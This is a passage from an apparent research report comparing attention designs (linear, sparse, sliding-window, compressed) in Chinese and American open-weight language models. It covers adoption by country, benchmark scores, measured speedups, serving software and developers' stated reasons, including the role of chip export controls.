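None of DeepSeek's models in the gallery has a recurrent layer. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept V3's 61 MLA layers and added an indexer to each. V4 moved to compression.

DeepSeek first released DSA in September 2025, in an experimental version of V3.2, and Z.ai adopted it less than five months later. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, had 92 full-attention layers with GQA. GLM-5, released in February 2026, had 78 layers with MLA and DSA. Tencent switched to DSA later that year. Its Hy3-preview, released in April, used full attention in all 80 layers, while Hy4-preview, released in August, used DSA in all 78.

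Between late 2025 and August 2026, six large Chinese developers stopped using full attention in at least some layers of their main models. DeepSeek was first, followed by Alibaba and Z.ai in February, MiniMax in June, Moonshot in July and Tencent in August.

### Linear and sparse layers in one model

Two of these routes have since led to the same combination of linear and sparse attention. Moonshot and Alibaba began with linear attention and later made the remaining attention layers sparse. Z.ai began with sparse attention in every layer, then replaced about three quarters of those layers with Moonshot's KDA. The resulting model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 34 KDA layers and 11 layers with MLA and DSA. It came out on August 26, 2026, the same day as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

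The two methods complement each other because recurrent layers shrink the cache and selection reduces how much of the remaining cache each query reads. The cache grows by 11 KiB per token in GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with 87.8 KiB in GLM-5.2. At 1,048,576 tokens, the cache takes up 11 GiB instead of about 88 GiB. Part of the difference comes from having fewer layers, 45 instead of 78, but the average cache per layer is also less than a quarter as large.

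StepFun's Step-5 Preview, from September 2026, has a similar design, but it combines 23 sparse layers with 69 sliding-window layers instead of recurrent ones. None of these models has a layer that applies ordinary softmax attention to the whole text, although their indexers still scan all of it.

### Developers outside China

Nvidia, which makes AI chips, chose recurrent layers for its own open-weight models. Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 full-attention layers. Super (March 2026) has 40 and 8, and Ultra (June 2026) has 48 and 12. These models have a smaller share of full-attention layers than Kimi K3 or the Qwen hybrids. A chip shortage at Nvidia can hardly explain this, although its customers may well be short of chips.

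Most other American developers chose sliding windows. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model alternates 18 window layers with 18 full-attention layers. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 52 window layers and 10 full ones, and Gemma 4 31B has 50 and 10. Meta first used chunks. In Llama 4, released in April 2025, 36 layers attend only to the current chunk of the text and 12 attend to all of it. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 46 window layers and 16 full ones. Amazon's Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model released on December 1, 2026, also uses windows.

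IBM's record is less consistent. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* describes Granite 4.0, from October 2025, as having nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. But Granite 4.1 30B, from April 2026, has 64 full-attention layers and no Mamba. IBM had also made at least one Granite 4.0 model with full attention, so it may be developing both designs in parallel rather than abandoning Mamba.

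Two earlier returns to full attention are easier to explain. Mistral Small 3.1 dropped the sliding-window attention of older Mistral models, and Microsoft's Phi-4 dropped that of Phi-3-medium. Their maximum context lengths, 128,000 and 16,384 tokens respectively, are short enough for full attention to be practical in models of their size. Developers in several countries have therefore gone back to full attention, regardless of their access to chips.

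Developers also readily adopt designs from other countries. The South Korean company Upstage used Moonshot's KDA in Solar Open 2, which has 36 KDA layers and 12 full-attention layers. A German consortium used the Nemotron 3 Nano architecture unchanged for its Soofi S model. The French developer Mistral based Mistral Large 3 closely on DeepSeek-V3, including its full attention with MLA.

### Adoption by country

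The next table covers the gallery's models released since September 2025, when Qwen3-Next appeared, and sorts them by country. It leaves out five models that smaller companies built on Chinese models, because those companies did not choose the type of attention themselves.

| Attention | China | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Sliding windows and full attention | 6 | 14 | 6 |
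| Linear attention and full attention | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Mamba-2 and full attention | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Short convolutions and full attention | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sparse or compressed attention in nearly all layers | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse attention with linear or window layers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **41** | **26** | **12** |

Full attention accounts for 32% of the Chinese models in this sample and 12% of the American ones. If hardware scarcity were the main reason for giving up full attention, the Chinese share should be the lower one. Some developers have many entries in the sample (Google has five for Gemma 4 alone), so it is fairer to count each developer once. By that count, 9 of 13 Chinese developers and 8 of 11 American ones released at least one model with an alternative to full attention, a difference too small to be meaningful.

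American developers also moved away from full attention earlier than Chinese developers. The gallery has 11 Chinese models from January to August 2025, all with full attention in every layer. In the same months, Google, Meta and OpenAI released five models with windowed or chunked attention. MiniMax-01, a Chinese model that the gallery doesn't cover, is an exception.

The kind of alternative differs by country. Every model in the table with learned sparse selection is Chinese, and so is every model with linear attention except Solar Open 2. No Chinese model uses Mamba-2. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, each major Chinese developer has its own approach to attention, whereas American developers other than Nvidia mostly share one.

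A weaker version of the scarcity explanation could still be true. Sliding windows are simple and old, while sparse selection and KDA took years of research and special software. A shortage might have made Chinese developers more willing to do that work, even if it didn't make them more willing to move away from full attention. But the two groups also build different products. Many of the American models are small ones that people run on their own computers, and the leading American developers keep their largest models closed. OpenAI and Google may use sparse or linear attention in models whose design they don't disclose. If so, the contrast in the table is partly a result of secrecy.

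The 20 models that kept full attention have little in common. The Chinese ones are MiniMax M2, M2.5 and M2.7, Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, GLM-4.7, Hy3-preview, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite, ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking, Weibo's VibeThinker-3B, and Nanbeige 4.1 and 4.2. The American ones are Granite 4.1, Cisco's Antares and Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B, which compresses each token's vectors but still compares all tokens. The others are Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small 4 and Sarvam's two models. Ten of the 20 have fewer than 110 billion parameters, and most of the larger ones have successors with a different design.

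### Independent test scores

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Its agent score covers tasks that a model does with tools. The table gives the scores listed in Raschka's gallery in October 2026.

| Model | Released | Attention | Total score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | full | 22.8 | 14.7 |
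| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | sparse | 26.1 | 25.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | full | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | April 2026 | windows and full | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | compressed | 36.0 | 44.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Mamba-2 and full | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | sparse | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | linear and full | 43.6 | 51.9 |
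| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | linear and sparse | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | linear and sparse | 39.8 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | compressed and sparse | 39.5 | 52.8 |
| Step-5 Preview | September 2026 | windows and sparse | 43.7 | 49.7 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | September 2026 | windows and full | 46.3 | 54.9 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | windows and full | 38.9 | 42.8 |

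The models with newer attention designs score far higher than the full-attention models, but they were also released later. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, all released in April, are roughly similar in size, with 744 billion to 1.02 trillion parameters. Each uses a different kind of attention, yet their total scores are within one point of each other. The six models released from July to September use five different combinations of layers, yet their agent scores all fall between 49.7 and 55.1.

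Some pairs of models have the same attention layers but different training. Comparing their scores gives an idea of how much factors other than attention can change them.

| Models | Attention in both | Total score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B → Qwen3.8 27B | 48 linear, 16 full | 21.4 → 33.7 | 17.8 → 45.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro → MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | 60 window, 10 full | 26.0 → 46.3 | 22.2 → 54.9 |
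| Nemotron 3 Super → Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 40 Mamba-2, 8 full | 12.8 → 26.5 | 0.6 → 26.0 |

In each pair, scores on agent tasks rose by more than 25 points within seven months, with no change in the mix of attention layers. In the matched experiments, changing the attention usually moved a score by only a few points. A comparison of whole models would not reveal an effect that small, whether it raised or lowered the score.

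Developers also tend to change other parts of a model when they change its attention. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but attributes the gain jointly to its attention, new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash also changed both the attention and the connections between layers.

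More recent results suggest the same conclusion. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) includes results from two independently run agent tests. On AutomationBench-AA, K3.1 Pro scored 73.3, Ergo 70.0 and Muse Spark Open 49.7. On Briefcase-AA, which rates models by comparing their work, they scored 1,672, 1,615 and 1,281 respectively. Ergo and Muse Spark Open both use windowed attention, but Ergo's scores are much closer to those of K3.1 Pro, which has linear and sparse attention layers.

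These scores show that a model can be good at agent work without full attention. On AutomationBench-AA, K3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 68.5, and 3.1 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On this kind of task, better training can more than make up for any quality these designs lose.

The gallery's index has separate scores for general, scientific, coding and agent tasks, but none for long documents. Agent tasks are only a partial substitute, because an agent can search for a file again or keep notes instead of remembering everything it has read. Moonshot, K3's developer, reports that the model scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, with a million-token window and no trimming of its history. But the score doesn't measure how often K3 had to retrieve something from far back. The matched experiments showed a weakness in answering questions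 about documents, which could therefore persist in the largest models without lowering any of the scores in these tables.

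## Speeds measured on real chips

Operators and users notice how long a model takes to run. Measured speedups are usually smaller than the calculated savings in operations and bytes, because chips run the new operations less efficiently and because the first software for them was immature.

### Why 28 times less arithmetic is 14 times faster

At a million tokens, MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) does 28.4 times less arithmetic than GQA with the same heads. On H800 chips, Lai and colleagues measured speedups of 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decode.

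The decode result is close to what memory traffic allows. For each earlier token, a GQA layer in the test model reads 2,048 bytes of keys and values. An MSA layer reads only 2,048 tokens in full, but its indexer reads a key for every token, which takes 256 bytes per token with 16-bit numbers. At a million tokens, the chip reads 2 GiB per layer with GQA and 260 MiB with MSA, a ratio of 7.9. Memory bandwidth limits both, so most of the arithmetic that MSA saves doesn't speed up decoding. Storing the index keys in 8 bits would raise the ratio to 15.5.

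In prefill, computing power limits full attention, so reducing arithmetic saves time. But MSA takes about twice as long per operation as full attention. Lai and colleagues attribute this to less regular memory access and to the steps around the arithmetic, such as ranking the blocks, listing which queries chose each block and gathering those queries. Attention to the selected blocks probably explains little of this difference, since it accounts for only 11% of MSA's arithmetic at this length.

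Speed depends heavily on the kernels, the small programs that each run one operation on a GPU. The standard PyTorch routine takes 33.8 milliseconds to pick the best 16 of 4,096 blocks for each token of a 512K-token text, while MiniMax's kernel takes 7.9. Blocks that many queries select can also cause delays. Nearly every query selects the first block of the text, so a single processor handling that block would finish long after the others. MiniMax's software splits the work on such blocks among many processors.

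According to SemiAnalysis, the MiniMax M3 model card gives different speedups at a million tokens, 9 times in prefill and 15 times in decode. These figures compare M3 with M2, so they include the effects of changes unrelated to sparse selection.

Three of M3's 60 layers keep full attention. If the other 57 run 14.2 times as fast in prefill, attention across all 60 runs only 8.6 times as fast as it would with full attention in every layer. The same calculation for decode gives 5.7. Compared with M2, which has 62 layers and stores twice as many bytes per token in each, the decode figure rises to about 12. Number formats, batch sizes or other differences between the models could account for the rest of the claimed 15.

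### Kimi Linear from 4K to a million tokens

Moonshot compared Kimi Linear with a model of the same size that used MLA in every layer. The table combines data from *Kimi Linear* with chart labels from a Chinese translation, *Kimi 线性* (2025). Values marked "about" were matched to lengths by their order on the chart.

| Text length | Prefill speedup | Decode speedup, larger batches | Decode speedup, one request |
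|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | none | little or none | – |
| 16K | none | – | – |
| 128K | significant | 4.0 | – |
| 256K | – | about 4.8 | – |
| 512K | 2.3 | about 5.7 | about 1.8 |
| 1M | 2.9 | 6.3 | about 2.2 |

Only 7 of Kimi Linear's 27 layers have a growing cache, so it reads about a quarter as much cache as the MLA model, which could make attention at most 3.9 times as fast. The larger decode speedups come from batching, because a smaller cache leaves room to serve more users with each read of the parameters. A busy service handling very long texts can therefore get the well-known sixfold speedup. A single request would get about a third of that speedup, because the rest of the model takes the same time in both versions.

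The prefill column also gives some indication of training speed, because training and prefill both process many tokens in parallel. Moonshot trained these models mainly on texts of 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid was no faster at that length. Linear layers therefore probably did little to relieve a shortage of chips for the main training run. They would help more in reinforcement learning, where the model generates long answers.

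On long texts, a hybrid's remaining full-attention layers become the bottleneck. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, restricted those layers in six released models to a window of recent tokens, the first 256 tokens, and the pages of the cache that best matched the query. They didn't change any model parameters, and average accuracy on 21 long-text tests stayed within half a percentage point of the unrestricted models' accuracy.

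| Model | Speedup at 64K | Speedup at 256K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.26 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 1.20 | 2.23 |
| Ornith-1.0-397B | 1.16 | 2.06 |

On short texts, every restricted version was slower than the original. Scoring the pages took the most time, so the software scored them only once every 32 tokens. Kimi K3 still uses full attention in its 24 MLA layers. Its successor K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use sparse attention in such layers, probably because of the same bottleneck.

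### Faster kernels for recurrent layers

Bandwidth limits the speed of KDA's recurrence on an H100 even in training and prefill, and a kernel that moves data unnecessarily makes this worse. Moonshot released a faster set of kernels, FlashKDA, in April 2026. According to Aesop Academy (2026), Moonshot found that prefill on the H20 ran 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast with FlashKDA as with flash-linear-attention, the open-source library used before. The gain was largest for batches of texts of different lengths.

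This compares two programs on one chip, so it doesn't show how the H20 compares with the H100. The documentation for *FlashKDA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) links to a benchmark for the H20, so Moonshot evidently cared about speed on this restricted chip, although the kernels run on any Nvidia chip from the H100's generation onward.

Others soon improved on FlashKDA. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, optimised it for the H100, and vLLM tested those changes on newer chips within a day and adopted them, according to its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports that kernels from another library, FlashInfer, ran 1.96 times as fast as FlashKDA on Nvidia's B200 after a team of AI agents ported them. On AMD's MI350X, the agents' own kernels ran 3.01 times as fast as the ones vLLM used in production.

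Gains this large suggest that Kimi Linear could run faster with current software than Moonshot measured in 2025. Better kernels can bring it closer to the bandwidth limit but can't raise that limit.

### A state that needs 32-bit numbers

Servers often store a KV cache in 8 or even 4 bits per number, but they tend to keep recurrent states in 32 bits because rounding errors in a state carry over into later ones. In K3, one head's state takes 64 KB at 4 bytes per number, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that reading and writing this state makes up most of KDA's memory traffic during decode.

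FlashKDA also accepts 16-bit states, which would halve that traffic. A bug that LMSYS describes shows why developers are cautious. An early version of its software calculated the decay with a slightly different formula in one place, so the model's state gradually drifted from the right values even though its answers looked correct. LMSYS fixed this by reusing the exact decay values from the first calculation. By late 2026, developers had learned to handle the precision problem, mostly by using 32-bit numbers.

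### Reusing the start of a conversation

A server can resume from a recurrent state only if it saved a copy of that state. Suppose it saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and a new request shares its first 100,000 tokens with an old one. The server restores the state at 96,000 tokens and reprocesses the next 4,000.

The two main open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang, now choose more carefully which copies of the model's state to keep. vLLM can wait until a second request shares a passage before saving the state at the end of it, so texts that nobody reuses don't fill the memory. SGLang saves a copy where a new request branches off from an old one, since later requests may branch off there too. It also puts the copying in the same queue as the model's calculations so that the GPU doesn't overwrite a state while copying it.

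DeepSeek-V4 has a milder form of the problem. A block that the model hasn't finished compressing depends on at most the last 128 tokens. vLLM therefore treats these partial results as a sliding window, which lets it reuse existing code for caching and for moving data between servers.

### Undoing rejected guesses

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model rejects a token, the server can delete that token's entries from a KV cache, but it can't remove the token from a recurrent state that already includes it.

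The simplest solution is to save the state after every guess. With eight positions to check, K3 would need eight copies of the state per request, or about 430 MB on each of eight GPUs. SGLang instead saves the inputs to each update, which take up 32 times less memory. Once the large model has checked the guesses, SGLang starts from the last confirmed state and repeats only the accepted updates. The freed memory lets the server handle several times as many requests at once, though each request runs no faster.

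Speculative decoding now works well with K3. vLLM used it to raise the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on programming tasks and 2.6 on creative writing.

For DeepSeek-V4, the server also has to undo compression. In *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, Liu and Li (2026) let the draft model propose several continuations. Two continuations with the same beginning compress into different entries, so the software keeps each one's entries in temporary memory until the large model accepts one. This raised throughput on V4-Flash by up to 18.5% compared with drafting a single continuation.

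### What servers achieve in practice

LMSYS recorded how each improvement to SGLang changed K3's speed for one user without speculative decoding, as it rose from 44 to 113 tokens per second. Faster communication between chips contributed 28 of the 68 tokens per second gained, while combining KDA's recurrence with the steps around it contributed fewer than two, so the recurrence was evidently a minor part of the delay. vLLM reports something similar for DeepSeek-V4. Merging small operations made some of them 10 to 20 times as fast, but running independent steps of the attention layer in parallel reduced the total delay by only 5 to 6% in small batches.

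SemiAnalysis tested K3 independently by replaying recorded sessions of a programming agent. The median turn had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and the median session had 65 turns. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips had room for 3.25 million cached tokens after loading the parameters. Throughput rose until the server handled eight sessions at once. With more sessions, they pushed one another's caches out of memory, and the share of input that the server reused fell below 10%, although 95% was theoretically reusable.

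So even a model in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent can run out of memory on agent work. Some memory is wasted because each GPU holds a full copy of the MLA cache when several GPUs split K3's calculations in the usual way. SGLang can instead divide the cache among the GPUs by token position, which lets eight GPUs hold 7.9 times as much text, but they then have to exchange partial results once per layer.

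These tests show how usable K3 and DeepSeek-V4 are, but they can't show how much of the speed comes from the attention design because none includes a full-attention version of either model.

### Software for Huawei chips

When vLLM announced support for DeepSeek-V4, its own version was mainly for Nvidia GPUs, but separate plug-ins already supported the model on Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's chips. The announcement gives no speeds on either company's chips. Huawei's engineers reached 614 TFLOPS on the 910C, but that was for the older MLA design.

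When Kimi K3 launched, by contrast, vLLM listed support for Nvidia and AMD chips but not Huawei's, and FlashKDA requires an Nvidia GPU. The obstacle is probably software rather than Huawei's hardware. At 40 operations per byte, memory bandwidth would limit KDA's recurrence to about 128 TFLOPS on the 910C, almost the same as the limit of 134 on an H100, but someone still has to write kernels that approach that speed.

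Moonshot published Nvidia kernels for KDA and tested them on the H20, which fits a developer working with restricted Nvidia chips. If it had chosen KDA mainly to run on Huawei chips, it would have had good reason to publish Huawei kernels first, though it may have private software for Huawei.

### A consumer graphics card

Kimi Linear illustrates how much context a hybrid could hold on a home computer, though the figures here are calculated limits, not measurements. Its 48 billion parameters take 24 GB at 4 bits each, which might leave about 6 GB for the cache on a 32 GB card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. That is enough for about 740,000 tokens, compared with about 190,000 if all 27 layers used MLA.

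Speed depends on how much data the card has to read for each new token. The 3 billion active parameters take 1.5 GB. At 4,000 tokens, the cache adds about 0.1 GB or less in either version, so the two would be about equally fast. At 128K, it adds 1.1 GB in the hybrid and 4.1 GB in the full-attention version, which would make the hybrid about twice as fast. Home users rarely process many requests together, so they usually don't get the sixfold gain, but the hybrid lets them fit almost four times as much text.

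### The text lengths at which each design pays

*Challenges in Deploying Long-Context Transformers* (2024) concluded from calculations that linear attention brings little improvement below about 50,000 tokens. Moonshot later measured no prefill gain at 16K tokens and a clear gain at 128K, which is consistent with that conclusion.

MSA probably breaks even in prefill at around 8,000 tokens. It halves the arithmetic at that length, but if each operation takes twice as long, as it does at a million tokens, the total time is unchanged.

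| Design | Little or no speedup | Clear speedup | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 hybrid with KDA, prefill | up to 16K | by 128K | measured |
| 3:1 hybrid with KDA, decode with many users | 4K | 4 times at 128K | measured |
| MSA in place of GQA, prefill | about 8K | 14.2 times at 1M | estimated, then measured |
| Selection added to a hybrid's full-attention layers, decode | short texts (slower) | about 1.2 times at 64K, over 2 times at 256K | measured |
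| Sliding window | up to the window's length | well beyond it | calculated |
| Compression in DeepSeek-V4 | – | cache 8.7 times smaller than V3.2's at 1M | calculated |

Most agent sessions in SemiAnalysis' test are long enough for these designs to be worthwhile, but short chats are not. A company that has too few chips but serves mostly short chats would gain almost no speed by changing its models' attention design. A chip shortage therefore gives only developers who also expect long texts a strong reason to adopt these designs.

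## The reasons developers give

Developers of open-weight models mostly cite long reasoning and long agent tasks as their reasons for replacing full attention. People at Chinese AI companies told visitors a great deal about chip shortages, but they were mostly talking about computing power in general.

### Reasons in technical reports and company posts

Two Chinese developers gave nearly the same reason in October 2025. In *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot describes inference as a growing bottleneck for agents and reinforcement learning, and blames full attention's quadratic computation and growing cache. In *Every Attention Matters*, a report on Ant Group's Ring-linear models, Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) want longer training texts and longer answers. They also cite a hardware limit, memory bandwidth, but describe it as a property of GPUs generally.

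Both developers also argue that quality had caught up. Moonshot acknowledges that linear attention used to do worse than full attention even on short texts, and credits decay and the delta rule with narrowing the gap. In Ant's tests, hybrids reached a lower loss than full attention with the same amount of training computation. Ant therefore used seven linear layers for each full-attention layer in its larger model and four in its smaller one. Its linear layers had a fixed decay, the kind that MiniMax abandoned the same month.

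MiniMax wrote most openly about computing power. In its post on M2, it asks whether anyone with infinite compute would bother with linear or sparse attention, and calls the field "a race to save compute". It expects the benefits of these methods to appear gradually, as GPU computing power grows more slowly and texts get longer. This argument rests on scarce compute, but every developer faces that kind of scarcity. MiniMax was also defending its return to full attention at the time, so limited computing power had not been enough to rule out full attention.

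Alibaba introduced Qwen3-Next in September 2025 in response to two trends, longer texts and larger models. Z.ai said it used DeepSeek Sparse Attention in GLM-5 to lower deployment cost. *DeepSeek-V4* cites long reasoning and agent tasks, along with the longer-term aim of exploring models that keep learning while in use.

Lai and colleagues say they developed MiniMax Sparse Attention for agents, work on entire code repositories and persistent memory. They kept the softmax partly to reuse existing software and hardware, and chose large blocks partly so that the method would run well on more kinds of GPU. Alibaba uses sparse attention in the Qwen4 preview to shorten the delay on long texts, according to its model card, as quoted by SemiAnalysis. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives two reasons for its KDA hybrid: a state that doesn't grow with the text and better test scores than Gated DeltaNet.

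| Model | Date | Main reason given | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | longer texts, larger models | demand |
| Ring-linear | October 2025 | long answers, lower loss | demand, quality |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | agents, reinforcement learning, better scores | demand, quality |
| MiniMax M2 (full attention) | October 2025 | alternatives not yet good enough, though compute is finite | quality, general scarcity |
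| GLM-5 | February 2026 | cheaper deployment | demand or scarcity |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | long reasoning, agents, many documents | demand |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | agents, code, memory | demand |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | larger models, cheaper tokens | demand or scarcity |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | less delay on long texts | demand |
| AliceAI-Foundation | November 2026 | fixed memory, better scores | demand, quality |

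None of these passages mentions export controls. A developer could want a cheaper model because it has too few chips or because it has too many customers.

### Why reinforcement learning needs fast decoding

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, as it does when serving customers. Decode speed therefore limits training too, especially for reasoning models, which generate very long attempts.

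When the 60-layer example model writes an answer of 32,768 tokens, an H100 spends at least 39 seconds rereading the cache. For an answer eight times as long, the rereading takes 64 times as long, or 42 minutes. In the 3:1 hybrid, reading the cache and updating the recurrent state take about 12 seconds for the shorter answer and 11 minutes for the longer one.

Batching doesn't reduce this time, because every attempt has its own cache. A training step with 1,000 of the longer attempts would need 700 chip-hours for attention's memory traffic in the full-attention model and about 180 in the hybrid. Agent tasks make the texts even longer. The abstract of Moonshot's technical report on K3 lists reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens.

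Ordinary pre-training benefits much less. According to Han and colleagues, linear attention has a clear advantage only beyond about 8,000 tokens, while most pre-training uses texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. This agrees with Moonshot's speed measurements. It also helps explain when efficient attention spread, because it saved developers little in training until they spent heavily on reinforcement learning and long answers.

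### Cheap tokens

Agents repeatedly send the same history to the model, so their users pay mainly for input. Moonshot says in its launch post for K3 that KDA and the reuse of earlier computation let it offer a competitive price despite the model's size. A million input tokens cost $3.00, or $0.30 if the server can reuse its earlier work, and a million output tokens cost $15.00. Moonshot reports that in programming work it can reuse earlier computation for over 90% of input.

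In SemiAnalysis' test, the medians for an agent's turn were 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. At these prices, a turn of that size costs about 9 cents if 90% of the input is reused and 43 cents if none is. The output accounts for less than one cent. A smaller cache lets a server keep more conversations ready for reuse, so the attention design affects the cost of the input, which is the larger part of the bill.

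Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to lower prices. War on the Rocks describes price wars that destroy margins across the industry. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that users around the world now see Chinese models as competitive in ability and far cheaper. But prices don't reliably show what attention costs. K3's output costs about 17 times the $0.87 DeepSeek charged for V4-Pro in May 2026, although K3 uses only about twice as many parameters per token. Margins also differ between companies, and Z.ai claims a gross margin of 50% despite the price wars.

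Price competition can also be hard to separate from a shortage of chips. According to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power. A more efficient model lets a company in that position serve more paying customers on the same chips, while a company with plenty of chips would benefit mainly through lower costs.

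According to the same newsletter, DeepSeek concentrated in V4 on reducing the resources needed to process long texts after training. Moonshot argues that open-weight developers must also train larger models, or the gap to the best closed ones will widen. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, compared with 1.6 trillion and 49 billion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot used more computation on each token while reducing the amount needed for attention, which suggests that it wanted to use its chips differently as well as use fewer of them.

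### Nvidia, Google and IBM

American developers give similar reasons. Nvidia presented its Nemotron-H hybrids in 2025 as a way to make inference cheaper at a time when reasoning models were writing longer answers. Google said it increased the share of sliding-window layers in Gemma 3 because the cache grows on long texts. IBM promoted Granite 4.0's Mamba-2 layers as a way to save memory and run models on cheaper GPUs.

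IBM cites its customers' limited hardware, not its own. MiniMax may also want to support many kinds of GPU because of the hardware its customers have. Companies on both sides of the export controls use the same arguments, so these arguments show only that a developer can have enough reason to change its attention design without the controls, not that the controls caused the change.

### What Chinese researchers say about chips

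The clearest link between limited resources and model design comes from a July 2024 interview, which predates most of the models discussed here. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and that it studied new model structures to get more ability from limited resources. The design under discussion was MLA, a form of full attention. Liang traced it to a young researcher's idea about how attention had developed, so curiosity also played a part.

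In spring 2026, a group of mostly American writers and researchers visited Chinese AI companies and asked about computing power. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports that all the companies wanted more Nvidia chips for training and would buy them if they could. They spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference, which many had access to. The article doesn't connect the shortage to linear or sparse attention.

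Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), whose title compares Chinese AI to Toyota's victory over Detroit, covers visits to 14 organisations, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and Ant. Every laboratory told the visitors that a lack of computing power made it run fewer experiments and train smaller models. According to the article, American researchers also complain about a lack of computing power, and Microsoft and Anthropic say shortages have cost them revenue.

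Fewer experiments could slow the adoption of new attention designs. MiniMax notes the irony that research meant to save computing power needs so much of it for testing. A shortage of computing power therefore makes such designs both more valuable and harder to test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that companies with fewer chips may have an advantage, because their training runs are smaller and a risky design that fails wastes less. But it also argues that companies with more chips have efficiency advantages of their own.

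### From one tour to an "efficiency moat"

The Huxiu article is a slightly shortened Chinese translation of an article by Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View. PulseAugur's *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls* lists the English original as *Inside the Chinese AI labs where America's AI controls created its toughest competition*. Exponential View (2026) also summarised the argument in a separate edition, saying that export controls "suffocated" Chinese companies and led them to develop an "efficiency moat". The companies themselves described the shortage, but it was Azhar and Petrovic who concluded that it had made the companies efficient.

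Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese developers had about as much computing power for training at the end of 2025 as American developers had in mid-2023, which should put Chinese models at least two years behind. DeepSeek puts the actual gap at three to six months, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, puts it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic conclude that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of computing power as a standard scaling law predicts.

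That law assumes training efficiency stays roughly constant, but methods improved everywhere between 2023 and 2025. An American developer limited to its 2023 computing power would also have built a much better model in 2025, so part of the four- to sevenfold advantage is probably general progress. The calculation also concerns training, where linear and sparse attention save little on texts of ordinary length. MLA is again the main example of a method spreading among Chinese developers.

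Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expresses doubt that DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 are strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency, because most advances made in either China or the United States soon reach the other. Kimi K2 uses full attention, so this argument doesn't settle what the newer attention designs contribute.

### How reliable these statements are

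Several of the accounts from China describe the same meetings. Huxiu lists the Interconnects writers and an Understanding AI reporter among Azhar and Petrovic's companions, so their articles are not independent evidence that every company was short of chips. The visitors also drew different lessons, which could both be true. Azhar and Petrovic wrote about an efficiency moat, while Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concluded that shortages were holding Chinese AI back.

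In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a Briton who visited with American experts writes that the companies clearly saw the group as part of their international marketing. Companies have reason to stress the chip shortage if they want more chips, or how well they cope with it if they want customers.

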